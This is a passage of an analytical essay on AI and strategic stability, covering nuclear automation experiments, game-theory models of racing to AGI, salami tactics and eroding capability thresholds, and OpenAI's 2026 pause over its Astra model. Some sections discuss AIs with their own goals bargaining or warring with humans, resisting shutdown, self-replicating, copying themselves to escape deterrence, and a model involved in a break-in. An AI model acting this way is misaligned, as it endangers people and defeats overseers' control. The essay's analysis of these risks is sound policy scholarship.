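People can also use a machine to make their own threats more believable. A president who has threatened nuclear war may decide not to follow through, but an automatic system would launch anyway. The Soviet Union came close to building such a system, known as Perimeter or Dead Hand. Horowitz (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that, by most accounts, it would have passed launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the General Staff. People would therefore still have made the final decision. Experts disagree about whether the system was ever fully deployed.

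Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more credible. They ran experiments on two samples of the British public and one of 117 members of Parliament. Everyone read a scenario set in 2030, in which Russia has invaded Estonia and Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. The first version of the warning does not mention nuclear weapons. In the second, he threatens to launch at least one at Britain and other European countries if NATO ignores him. Half of the public respondents read that people would make the launch decision, and half read that an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected a NATO attack. The MPs read both the human and AI versions, in random order.

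| Automated compared with non-automated threat | Public, 2023 (800 people) | Public, 2024 (about 1,060) | MPs, 2024 (117) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia carries out the threat | 12 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| Support for defying the threat | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
| Estimated chance of accidental nuclear use | 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

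In the first public sample, 20 per cent strongly opposed defying the automated threat, while 11 per cent strongly opposed defying the human-controlled one. But in that version, Schwartz and Horowitz stated explicitly that a computer would make the final decision instead of Putin. When they removed this sentence for the later samples, the public still found the automated threat more credible but was not significantly less willing to defy it.

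The MPs put the chance that Russia would carry out its threat at about 39 per cent with or without automation, yet they were less willing to defy the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate for the automated threat because nobody can reason with a computer, or may have thought that backing down from it would be easier to justify. The two researchers infer that governments have a limited incentive to automate.

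Making the threat explicit had a more consistent effect. In the first public sample, 35 per cent thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied it after the vague warning, compared with 56 per cent after an explicit threat of either kind. Explicit threats also made people more supportive of increasing military spending, which would hurt Russia in the longer term.

The scenario also left out a large part of the problem by telling respondents that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed that the automatic system was switched on. A real government would have to prove this to an enemy that suspected a hidden override, without revealing how to disable the system. Horowitz expects states to have more reason to automate dangerously when they are less confident that they could retaliate after a nuclear attack. Advances in AI that made a disarming first strike look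 possible would therefore also make automation more tempting.

### Bargaining between people and AI

If AI systems acquire goals of their own, people may have to bargain with them as well as through them. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, asks what would happen if AIs had roughly as much power as humans and goals that conflicted with ours. The paper starts from Fearon's puzzle of why two sides fight when some peaceful deal would leave both better off.

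One reason two sides may fail to reach a peaceful settlement is that they disagree about who would win a war. Suppose war would destroy a fifth of everything at stake. If both sides think the chances are even, each expects 40 per cent of the total from fighting, so both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than that. But if each thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, each will hold out for at least 56 per cent, and no split can satisfy both.

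Goldstein expects such disagreements to be common. Human rivals have often fought before and know roughly what weapons the other has, whereas people and AIs have no earlier war to learn from. Scores on AI benchmarks can't be converted into chances of victory, and AIs may weigh the evidence differently from people. People may also be overconfident, because they find it hard to imagine AI as anything but an obedient tool. This uncertainty would make it easier for both sides to bluff.

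Goldstein's worry is nearly the opposite of Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo thinks AIs may be able to prove their commitments too easily, while Goldstein thinks their abilities and plans will be too hard to read. Both could be right, because a short program that makes one demand can be easy to check even if the system that wrote it is not. People would then know exactly what an AI demanded, but not whether refusing would hurt them more than giving in.

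People may also face the commitment problem of a declining state. Goldstein thinks this problem could be worse with AI, because AI's abilities may jump suddenly or grow faster as it improves itself. Some of the most likely disputes, such as whether AIs may improve themselves or whether people may switch them off, are also about power itself, so any concession would weaken the side that made it in the next round of bargaining.

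Once a war had started, the two sides might struggle to limit it. In Goldstein's illustrative numbers, each side gets 0.4 from a limited war and 0.1 from a total one. A side that fights without limits against a restrained enemy gets 0.3, and the enemy gets nothing. Each side therefore prefers to show restraint if the other does, but it should hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

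Schelling's armies could form that expectation because they had similar things to protect. AIs may have no civilians, cities or territory for us to spare in return for their sparing ours. Germ warfare would not harm them, and their data centres may be in the middle of human cities. AI trained on human writing would probably know which limits people expect each other to observe, which weakens the argument somewhat. But an AI would still have little reason to respect those limits if nothing of its own were at risk.

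Goldstein therefore suggests making AIs and people more alike as parties to a conflict. Governments could keep civilian and military AI clearly separate, or give AIs a territory of their own, perhaps in Antarctica. They could also give AIs a part in democratic government, or grant them property rights so that both sides would lose valuable trade if they fought. Goldstein also borrows an idea from the physicist Leo Szilard, who proposed in 1955 that nuclear powers publish a price list for attacks on cities. A list for AI might match each human city with a computing cluster. That would deter only an AI that cared about the cluster, and one that had already copied itself elsewhere might lose very little.

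## Does fear of a rival's breakthrough make both sides rush?

In Goldstein's example, each side gives up restraint if it fears that the other will. Schelling had studied a similar fear, which might lead nuclear powers to attack each other even though both wanted peace. Many writers on AI now expect this kind of fear to make states rush to build a system that all of those states think is dangerous.

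### The householder and the burglar

A householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think that the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder expects him to shoot, and either of them might then fire in self-defence. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. It can arise wherever moving first is an advantage, for example between business partners who could each run off with the firm's money.

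Two nuclear powers might face the choice in this table, which gives illustrative values for one of them. The other's values are the same.

| | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 4 | 0 |
| **Strike** | 3 | 1 |

If the rival waits with probability *w*, waiting is worth 4*w* on average and striking is worth 3*w* + (1 − *w*), or 1 + 2*w*. Waiting is better if *w* is above one half. If new missiles raise the value of striking first from 3 to 3.5, striking is worth 1 + 2.5*w*, and waiting is better only if *w* is above two thirds. Peace is still the best outcome for both countries, but each now needs to be more confident that the other will wait.

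Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, used the term "critical risk" for the chance of being struck at which a state would be indifferent between waiting and attacking. The new missiles lower the critical risk from one half to one third.

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two sides that calculate rationally could keep adding to each other's fear. In the version he published in *The Strategy of Conflict*, he found that they do not if each side knows how likely the other is to attack by mistake or out of sheer aggression. If that chance is above either side's critical risk, both attack at once. If it is below both, neither has a reason to attack, and because each knows this about the other, their fear does not grow.

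Fear spirals only if each side becomes gradually more likely to attack as its fear grows. If fear makes a householder more likely to shoot a burglar, the burglar will notice and become more afraid himself. Governments can get into the same spiral through their warning systems, even if nobody panics. A radar operator may mistake a seagull for a bomber, or a bomber for a seagull, and a government that grows more afraid of attack will order its forces to respond on weaker evidence. This makes a false alarm more likely, so its rival has reason to accept weaker evidence too. Both would be safer if both demanded stronger evidence, but neither can see what standard the other will apply in a crisis.

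### Why protected weapons calm the spiral

Suppose both countries move their missiles to submarines that no attack can find. Whoever strikes first will suffer full retaliation, so striking first is worth only 1, the same as when both strike. Suppose being struck first is also worth 1, since the country that is struck can still retaliate. Waiting is now worth 4*w* + (1 − *w*), or 1 + 3*w*, and striking is worth 1, so waiting is better if there is any chance that the rival will wait. A government whose missiles are safe can also risk ignoring a doubtful alarm.

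More weapons do not necessarily have this effect. Ellsberg considered a proposal to put American missiles on exposed launch sites in Europe. The missiles would add little to American retaliation, because a Soviet attack would destroy most of them, but they would do great damage if the Americans fired first. The Soviet government would therefore have more to lose by waiting and more reason to expect an American attack. Schelling calculated that 200 bombers safe from attack could be worth as much as 2,000 with a 10 per cent chance of surviving an attack.

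A country may gain by protecting its enemy's weapons. Schelling compared this to two partners who do not quite trust each other and keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, since otherwise they cannot do business.

### The case for racing

Most people who want the United States to race towards AGI accept that it is dangerous. According to *Against racing to AGI*, which opposes racing, they reason that AGI is possible soon and that a state that controls it before its rivals do could dominate them. They also think that it matters a great deal which state that is, and that at least one other state is already racing or will start. The paper quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, as writing that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". On this view, if a democracy holds back, AGI will still be built, and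 an authoritarian government will decide how to use it.

Advocates of speed also argue that moving fast reduces safety less than it seems to. Researchers may be able to learn how to control very powerful systems only by studying systems that are nearly as powerful, and those systems could then help with the research. Delay also postpones cures for diseases and other benefits. And if AI begins to speed up AI research, a country that hesitates for a few months may never catch up.

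Katzke and Futerman (2024) oppose racing in *The Manhattan Trap*, but one of their examples shows how strong the case for it can be. In the example, the United States is close to building superintelligence and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it would lose control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, and it considers Chinese domination as bad as losing control. On these estimates, a government that puts its own survival first should build the system, because holding back is twice as likely to end in disaster.

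In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that a faster, more open race would be safer because it would shorten the most dangerous time, a long period before AGI in which neither side knows how far the other has got. Miles Brundage argues in the same volume that speed is itself the danger, because competition makes companies and countries cut corners. Schelling's account of warning systems supports Kreps's point about uncertainty, but a faster race would also leave less time to check an alarm. Openness would help more than speed, but racing states have reasons to keep secrets.

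### When mutual caution is stable

In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) worked out when two countries could both hold back. In their model, each country chooses either a cautious programme or an accelerated one. The first country to build AGI gets *A*, and the second gets a smaller amount, *B*. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both suffer harm *c*, which covers misuse, loss of control and war.

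Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore brings an average gain of (½ − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this gain is greater than *c*, the countries are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and both will accelerate. If *c* is greater, neither has a reason to abandon mutual caution.

For example, let *A* be 10, *B* be 2 and *x* be one quarter, so that the gain is 2. If *c* is 3, the average results for one country are:

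| | Rival is cautious | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Be cautious** | 6 | 1 |
| **Accelerate** | 5 | 3 |

As in the burglar's problem, mutual racing is stable too. A country should be cautious only if the chance that its rival will be cautious is above two thirds. In general, the chance must be above the gain divided by *c*, so if *c* were 10, it would only have to be above one in five. Fear of a catastrophe therefore helps both countries hold back, unless one is certain that its rival will accelerate. That country will suffer the loss *c* whatever it does, so accelerating is better by 2, however large *c* is.

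Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until one of them builds AGI. Each can then threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates. This threat works best when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and cautious development is more profitable in the meantime than an all-out race. As AGI gets closer, the threat weakens, because there may be no later rounds in which to carry it out.

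### The suicide region

David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first written in 2025 and revised in May 2026, models a race already under way, in which two states must decide when to deploy an AGI that may be unsafe. Let *V* be the value of a working AGI, π the chance that it works as intended, *I* the cost of the investment, and *D* the harm to each state if it goes wrong. The state that deploys first gets π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I* on average. If the winner takes the whole prize, the other state gets −(1 − π)*D*. Both states face the same expected harm, so it doesn't affect the comparison, and going first is better whenever *V* exceeds *I*/π.

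Suppose that π is one half, *I* is 10 and *D* is 100. Going first is better than going second if *V* is above 20, but deploying is better than having no AGI only if *V* is above 120. If *V* is 60, the first state can expect to lose 30 and the second to lose 50. Both would prefer that nobody deployed, but each deploys to avoid coming second. Tan calls the range between 20 and 120 the "suicide region". If *D* rises to 1,000, the bottom of the range stays at 20 and the top rises to 1,020, so a worse catastrophe makes the region larger without deterring anyone.

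For comparison, Tan gives a formula for a nuclear first strike:

*V*ₙᵤ꜀ₗₑₐᵣ = [*I* + (1 − π)*D*] / π

Here *V*ₙᵤ꜀ₗₑₐᵣ is the smallest prize that would justify the attack, and *I* is the cost of attacking. π is now the chance that the attack destroys the enemy's arsenal before the enemy can retaliate, and *D* is the harm the attacker suffers if the attack fails to do so. With the same numbers, the prize must be worth at least 120, or 1,020 if *D* is 1,000. If the enemy protects its missiles so well that π falls to one tenth, the prize must be worth at least 1,000 with the original *D*. Greater harm from retaliation and better protection of the missiles therefore both deter an attack, as Schelling would expect.

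The same formula gives the top of the suicide region. The two cases differ only in what happens to a state that waits. Tan assumes that a nuclear power that waits survives with a payoff of 0, whereas a state that waits in the AI race still faces the danger from its rival's system. But the householder and the burglar cannot count on surviving if they wait. The contrast between nuclear weapons and AI therefore depends on both the technology and how each rival is expected to behave.

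### Is there still a choice not to race?

Tan's model can be changed slightly to allow for uncertainty about whether the rival will deploy. Suppose that if one state waits, the other deploys with probability *m*, and that if neither deploys, both get 0. Going first is then better if *V* is above [*I* + (1 − *m*)(1 − π)*D*]/π. If *m* is 1, this is Tan's threshold for AGI, and if *m* is 0, it is the nuclear formula. If *m* is one half, the threshold is 70 with the original *D* and 520 when *D* is 1,000. The size of the catastrophe, *D*, therefore affects the decision unless the rival is certain to deploy.

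Tan says that the RAND model describes the decision before a race has begun, so the two models may be right about different times. Tan predicts that a limited AI disaster would not slow a race, because it would only raise estimates of *D*. That follows if *m* stays at 1. But a disaster that frightened both governments might also make each less sure that the other would go ahead, and then *D* would matter again.

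*Against racing to AGI* argued in 2025 that states were not yet racing. Governments were spending relatively little on the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between countries, and anyone could download many leading models. The paper also argued that racing makes a rival more likely to race. This argument weakens the American calculation in Katzke and Futerman's example. If American restraint, backed by inspections, lowered the chance of a Chinese superintelligence from 20 to 5 per cent, the United States would do better to hold back.

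### Does waiting make anyone safer?

In Tan's model, more safety research raises π. But a state choosing between going first and going second faces the same π either way, so waiting does not reduce the danger from its rival. A state that thinks its own system is safer has an extra reason to hurry, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". This reason gets stronger as *D* increases. If the state puts its own chance of success at 60 per cent and its rival's at 50, with *I* at 10 and *D* at 100, it should deploy first however little the AGI is worth. Two states could both reason this way, though at least one would be wrong about which system was safer.

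The RAND model makes a similar assumption, since *c* is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Abraham and colleagues recognise that two accelerated programmes might be more dangerous than one. If *c* were 3 when one country accelerated and 6 when both did, a country whose rival was accelerating would get 1 from caution and 0 from accelerating too. It should then hold back whatever its rival did. A higher *c* for two programmes is plausible if the main danger is an accident, because each hasty project is another chance for one, but less so if the outcome depends entirely on whether the first AGI is safe.

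### What does the loser get?

Tan's results also change if the loser gets part of the prize. With the original numbers, giving the second state a 30 per cent share raises the bottom of the suicide region from 20 to 50. With an even split, neither state would gain by going first rather than second. Tan calculates the share needed to stop both states from deploying before it is in their joint interest, which is about 45 per cent in this example. A penalty on a state that deployed an unsafe system would also help, because only that state would bear it. But the penalty would have to be twice the harm to each state, which Tan admits nobody could pay, and no authority could collect it from a superpower.

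The loser of an AI race may keep something even without a deal. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence will survive AGI, a secure deterrent makes it safer to come second, much as submarines make it safer to wait in a nuclear crisis. A popular account of the suicide region from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, instead assumes that the loser faces "guaranteed defeat and the loss of sovereignty". That is worse than getting no share of the prize, so a state that expected it would deploy even sooner than Tan's model predicts.

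### If superintelligence would be decisive

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that the first state with superintelligence could defeat every other military, but they argue that anyone who believes this should be more reluctant to race, for three reasons. First, rivals who also believe it would have reason to attack the project before it succeeded. Second, a system that could defeat every army could also kill its makers if they lost control of it. Losing control would also be more likely, because one state could probably get far enough ahead only if AI improved extremely fast, which would leave little time to make it safe. Third, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their own country as it had over others, and could end the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

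Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a "trust dilemma", in which each would hold back if it expected the other to. They illustrate this with payoffs of 10 for each state if both hold back, 2 for a state that races alone, 1 each if both race, and 0 for a state that holds back while its rival races. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. Katzke and Futerman infer that inspections could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

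Whether fear makes both sides rush depends heavily on the value of racing alone. At one point, *Against racing to AGI* assigns each side a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. With these values, holding back is as good as racing only if a state is certain that its rival will hold back too. Cooperation would have to bring something more, such as joint work on safety, to make restraint the better choice. The paper argues that it would, but warns against relying on the exact numbers.

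The argument in *The Manhattan Trap* is good against people who expect superintelligence to be decisive but treat its dangers as minor. It is weaker against a government that has considered the dangers and still expects to control the system. The third danger may also not worry the leaders who decide, since they might expect to be in charge.

### Deploying early and attacking early

In an AI race, a state can "go first" by deploying its own system before it is safe or by attacking its rival's project before it is finished. Tan's model is about early deployment and Schelling's game is about preemptive attack, so a conclusion about one may not hold for the other.

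Attacking a rival's data centre and deploying AGI first differ in who suffers if the move goes wrong. A state that bombs a data centre invites retaliation it might have avoided by waiting, so the worse the war would be, the more it deters an attack. A state that deploys an unsafe AGI endangers everyone, but it might have suffered the same harm from its rival's system if it had waited. A country that is far behind cannot deploy first, but it can still attack.

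A leader that expects an attack has reason to finish quickly, and a laggard that sees the leader hurrying has reason to attack sooner. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state can race without much risk of war only under one of three conditions. Its rivals might not realise what is at stake, but then there would be no race to win. It might keep the project secret, which is unlikely for something so large. Or its rivals might expect to win themselves, which would mean a race so close that nobody had time for safety.

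A measure that prevents either an early attack or early deployment may do nothing to prevent the other. Fortified data centres make an attack less useful, but their owner may still deploy early for fear of coming second, and its rivals will find it harder to intervene. MAIM instead uses the threat of an early attack to discourage early deployment.

Inspections can help with both, but only for part of the race. If they show that a rival is years away from AGI, the leader can take its time. If they show that the leader has nearly built AGI, Tan expects the rival to deploy an unsafe system in self-defence. A rival with nothing to deploy might attack.

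### Evidence on leads and catch-up

The most useful evidence would be a record of how long lagging developers take to match each of the leaders' new abilities. If the gap stayed at a few months while AI did more and more of the research, that would count against the idea that the first state to automate research will leave its rivals behind. If the gap grew with each generation of models, the case for racing would be stronger.

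How the laggards caught up would also matter. They can do their own research, train their models on the answers of a rival's model (distillation) or steal the model itself. *Against racing to AGI* reports that AI companies were generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, on which only level five can resist the best-equipped states. Better security could turn a short lead into a long one if the laggards depend on theft or distillation, but it will make less difference if they depend on their own research.

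The length of a state's lead in AI does not show how much military advantage it gives. *Against racing to AGI* illustrates this with hypothetical numbered levels of AI, suggesting that a state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Military exercises and actual use would provide evidence of whether the newest systems let a state do things that a rival with slightly older ones cannot counter, such as finding the rival's submarines. The paper cites research suggesting that armies took a long time to turn earlier general-purpose technologies into military dominance. Extremely rapid improvement in AI might produce a larger lead, but it would also make it harder for the leading state to stay in control of its systems.

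Fast catch-up favours caution by making the prize for winning smaller, but it also gives the leader less time to test its systems before a rival overtakes it, which limits how far the United States could slow down alone. Researchers would need separate evidence to find out whether waiting makes anyone safer, such as data on whether extra months of testing lead developers to find and fix serious faults. Abraham and colleagues also note that coming second may sometimes be an advantage, because the second developer can benefit from the first one's efforts. If states could see that happening, they would have less reason to hurry.

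## Can a line hold when AI improves by small steps?

Two states that wanted to limit AI development would still have to agree on where to stop, and AI seldom reaches such a point in one jump. Each new model is a little better than the last at writing code, finding security flaws or doing research. Schelling distrusted limits of degree because a rival can pass them gradually, without taking any single step that seems worth fighting over.

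### Why small steps defeat a large threat

Schelling wrote in *Arms and Influence* that a child must have invented salami tactics. A child whose parents forbid him to go in the water sits on the bank with his feet in it and says he is not "in". If nobody objects, he stands up, and no more of him is wet than before. He then walks around at the same depth, goes slightly deeper, and before long his parents are shouting at him to stay in sight.

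The child gets away with it because nearly every commitment is vague in its details. No country will go to war because a few drunken soldiers have wandered over its border, so there is some level of trespass it will ignore, and it usually can't say what that level is. A rival can find out by stopping a convoy or flying over the border, then calling the incident a mistake if it meets resistance and trying something larger if it doesn't. The lecture notes *credible commitments* describe how the Soviet Union could take West Berlin this way, through a series of moves that are not plainly invasions: border clashes, then a division of troops to keep things calm, then a closed road, then an East German offer to feed the city.

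Suppose a defender loses 3 points with each step its rival takes. If it responds, it loses 10 points but undoes the latest step and prevents any more. A defender that judges each step separately will never respond, because it would be giving up 10 points to save 3. After ten steps it has lost 30. A more terrible threat doesn't help if carrying it out would also hurt the defender more, because the rival can then safely take bigger steps.

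A defender that looks ahead does better. Suppose it thinks the rival will take all ten steps with probability *p* and otherwise stop after one. Responding at once saves 3 + 27*p* on average, which is more than 10 if *p* is above about 26 per cent. If the first step can't be undone, the threshold rises to 37 per cent. But a defender that waits to be sure may wait too long. By the eighth step it has lost 21 and has only 9 left to save, so responding is no longer worthwhile.

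Salami tactics do not always work. The Soviet Union built up its position in Cuba gradually, but the United States did respond in 1962. Schelling added that a country that responds unreliably can still benefit from a reputation for occasionally overreacting, as if it had set a few booby traps at random. If each unanswered step gains the rival 3 and a response would leave the rival 27 worse off, the rival loses on average by taking the step whenever the chance of a response is above one in ten.

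### When small steps are tempting

*Salami Tactics* (Maass 2021) uses game theory to model when a state will choose this method. The state makes a small gain without asking, and its rival must decide whether to reverse it. The rival gives in if responding would be worse for it than the present and future losses it expects a response to prevent. Five conditions make the method more appealing, and most of them hold for AI.

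| Condition | In AI development |
|---|---|
| Responding is costly | True of sabotage, which could lead to war. Less true of export controls, or of a government's rules for its own companies |
| The step is hard to reverse | True once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work). Less true while the model stays on the developer's servers |
| The step is cheap | Usually true, since a better model also brings in revenue |
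| The rival can be persuaded not to fear further steps | Partly true. Each model looks like an improved product, but companies announce where they are heading |
| Further gains are likely | True, since each model can help to build the next |

Hitler justified annexing Austria by appealing to national self-determination, which gave foreign governments a reason to hope he would stop there. Many AI companies openly plan to automate AI research, so their rivals have little reason for a similar hope and better reason to look ahead than most victims of salami tactics have had.

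Maass illustrates the conditions with the American annexation of Florida in the early nineteenth century and Russia's seizures of territory in Georgia and Ukraine. He chose cases that fitted the model, so they are weak evidence that states hold back when the conditions are absent. He advises making the steps difficult to take, because a defender that threatens to respond afterwards has to start the fight itself. For AI, this favours controls that apply before training, such as limits on chips, over threats to sabotage a project that is nearly finished.

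### When nobody means to cross the line

Maass's definition covers only deliberate gains at a rival's expense, but most movement across AI thresholds is probably drift. A company trains a somewhat better model because its customers want one, not to test a foreign government's resolve. Drift can be harder to stop than a deliberate probe, because a probing state can withdraw and blame a junior officer, while a company that has drifted has customers and investors who depend on the new ability. Often the company also drew the line itself, so it has to enforce the limit on its own conduct, filling the roles of both parent and child in the example of the child in the water.

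A reputation for overreacting does little to prevent drift, because it deters only those who realise they are testing a limit. Other remedies in Schelling's account depend less on motive. One is to set a few widely separated thresholds, or base them on differences in kind, so that most steps cross no threshold and those that do are noticeable. This works badly if the ability grows smoothly, because a threshold then looks like any other point.

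Another option is an automatic response, like a trip wire. If the response is settled in advance, nobody has to decide at each step whether to accept a loss of 10 to prevent a loss of 3. But the trigger must be easy to recognise, or people will argue about whether it has been set off.

The defender can also track cumulative change by comparing each model with a fixed starting point instead of with the previous model. Whether a threshold does this depends on its wording. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) quotes early versions of two companies' rules on biological weapons. Anthropic measured added risk against what people could already learn from the search engines and textbooks of the time. Google asked whether a model increased a non-expert's ability to cause harm "compared to other means". If those other means come to include last year's models, ten models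 in a row could each add a little danger without any crossing the line.

### What has happened to the thresholds

A limit on training compute is exact, but it permits more capable models as algorithms improve. Suppose that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. After three years, a developer could stay within a limit of 10²⁵ operations and train a model that would have needed 8 × 10²⁵ at the start. A regulator could lower the limit each year, but it would have to estimate the rate of improvement, and each cut would restrict developers who had been within the law. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, adds that other countries may get no early warning if a little further training of an existing model is enough to produce a dangerous ability.

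Tests of dangerous capabilities are supposed to avoid this problem by measuring what a model can do. In 2023 Anthropic promised stricter safeguards once its models reached certain levels of ability, and hoped that reaching a level would also persuade other companies and governments to act. Anthropic (2026) reports that the levels were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly, so it can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models had appeared by the time such studies finished. It applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but because it was unsure of the risk, it had little evidence to persuade anyone else.

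Better tests may not solve this. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers, many of them from leading AI companies, about red lines for AI that automates AI research. Several described a trade-off: a benchmark score is easy to check, but the more precisely a line is defined, the further it gets from the danger that people are worried about. One called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". The researchers were split on whether to have them. (Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the split says little about the field as a whole.)

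Companies have also changed which capabilities count. Under OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, the company could release a model only if its risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards, and could develop it further only if the risk was "high" or lower. In April 2025 the company dropped the two lowest levels. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), it put self-replication, evading safeguards and resisting shutdown into new "research" categories. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes these as less well understood than the three areas the company formally tracks, which are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A capability now also has to be measurable to count, so a danger that nobody can test for has no threshold.

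The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI had downgraded or excluded key risks. It had stopped tracking persuasion, for example, but five months later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own list of critical capabilities. The two companies' lists moved apart, so a rival looking to them for a common line would find less agreement.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, attribute the problem to developers setting their own thresholds and using fear of an arms race to justify loose ones. They contrast this with nuclear power, where the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people and thought that society, not engineers, should decide what risk to accept. A limit on deaths still applies when reactors improve, but nobody can yet estimate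 the risk from an AI model well enough to use such a limit, so even an elected body would probably have to base its thresholds on capabilities instead.

### A threshold that brought a response

The best evidence that a line need not erode comes from August 2026. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls.

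Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models intended for release. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI gave up training time by taking these steps, but the threshold was not its only reason. The company also cited the break-in at Hugging Face, in which another of its models had just been involved.

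The line also weakened in some ways. The online commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that when OpenAI revised the framework in 2025, it had not yet specified what it would do at the Critical level. The company therefore had to work out much of its response when a model reached that level. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had done so. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the same day that a general release was coming soon, with the strongest cyber features limited to a small group of testers. Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI scored a model after safeguards, so whether those rules would have allowed this release depends on how much the safeguards reduced the risk. Meanwhile, the company was rewriting the framework again, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

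### Have several red lines already been passed?

The online essay *Smokey, This is not 'Nam* argues that AI has already crossed most plausible red lines, and that each time people have only argued about definitions. People once proposed that AI should not act independently online. Companies then allowed this with safeguards, and now sell it as a product, in some cases with a setting that turns off requests for human approval. Tests for autonomy have also stopped being informative. One reader describes how Anthropic asked 16 of its staff whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could probably replace an entry-level employee within three months. Eleven said no and five said yes or probably. The company then questioned the five again, but not the eleven.

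Other readers reply that passing a test is different from causing harm. One argues that a model can't supply the controlled ingredients, equipment or practical skill needed to make chemical weapons, and says the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $30 million on its factory. The essay's author thinks a small group could buy the equipment for far less, and benchmark scores can't settle which of them is right.

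The reply is right about what a test shows, but if only actual harm counts as crossing the line, the line gives no warning. If a test result counts, developers may cross the line with no visible effect, and people learn to ignore the next one. Karl von Wendt, whose earlier call for red lines the essay criticises, suggests a solution. He treats a red line as a rule about what developers may do, such as how much compute they may use or which safety tests they must run. Under such a rule, a developer who releases a model that fails its safety specification has crossed the line, even if no one gets hurt.

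### Tripwires and discrete events

Karnofsky proposes "tripwires", capabilities that would require a developer to have certain protections in place or delay its work. He suggests pairing each one with the hardest test that anyone could run in practice. A model that passed might still be harmless in the real world, but the developer should assume that the danger was real because no better test would be available.

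Only one of his six candidates, the ability to guide an amateur through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon, comes close to having a discrete trigger. A tester could give novices a harmless task of the same difficulty and see whether they finished it, though someone would still have to decide how many must succeed. The other five concern state weapons programmes, persuasion, two kinds of cyberattack and AI research, and each depends on a phrase such as "dramatically" or "far more damaging". If a model improves a little every month, there may never be a day when everyone agrees that it has reached one of these five.

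Actions make better triggers because a developer takes them on a particular day, such as starting a training run above a certain size, publishing a model's weights, or letting AI systems train a successor without human approval. But allowing an action with safeguards turns a yes-or-no line into a question of degree. Companies did this with online access for AI, and the argument was then about how many safeguards were enough.

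It also helps to decide beforehand what to do in case of doubt. Under the monitoring rules that OpenAI described in August, a likely breach of a critical security boundary sets off an alarm, and the teams on call are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company followed the same principle with Astra when it acted before it was sure. This is a good answer to the ambiguity that Anthropic found, because whoever wants to go ahead has to provide the proof. However, the monitoring alone uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it covers. Once models pass all the easy tests, such a rule will also stop work often, which gives a company more reason to rewrite it.

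Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence doesn't need precise lines. Most law, they say, relies on vague words such as "reasonable" and works well, while tax law, which depends on exact rules, is fragile. But a court can rule that a long series of small acts was unreasonable as a whole, and both sides have to accept the verdict. A government could hold its own companies to such a standard. Two rival governments have no court above them, so each would judge its own steps.

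### What a record of thresholds would show

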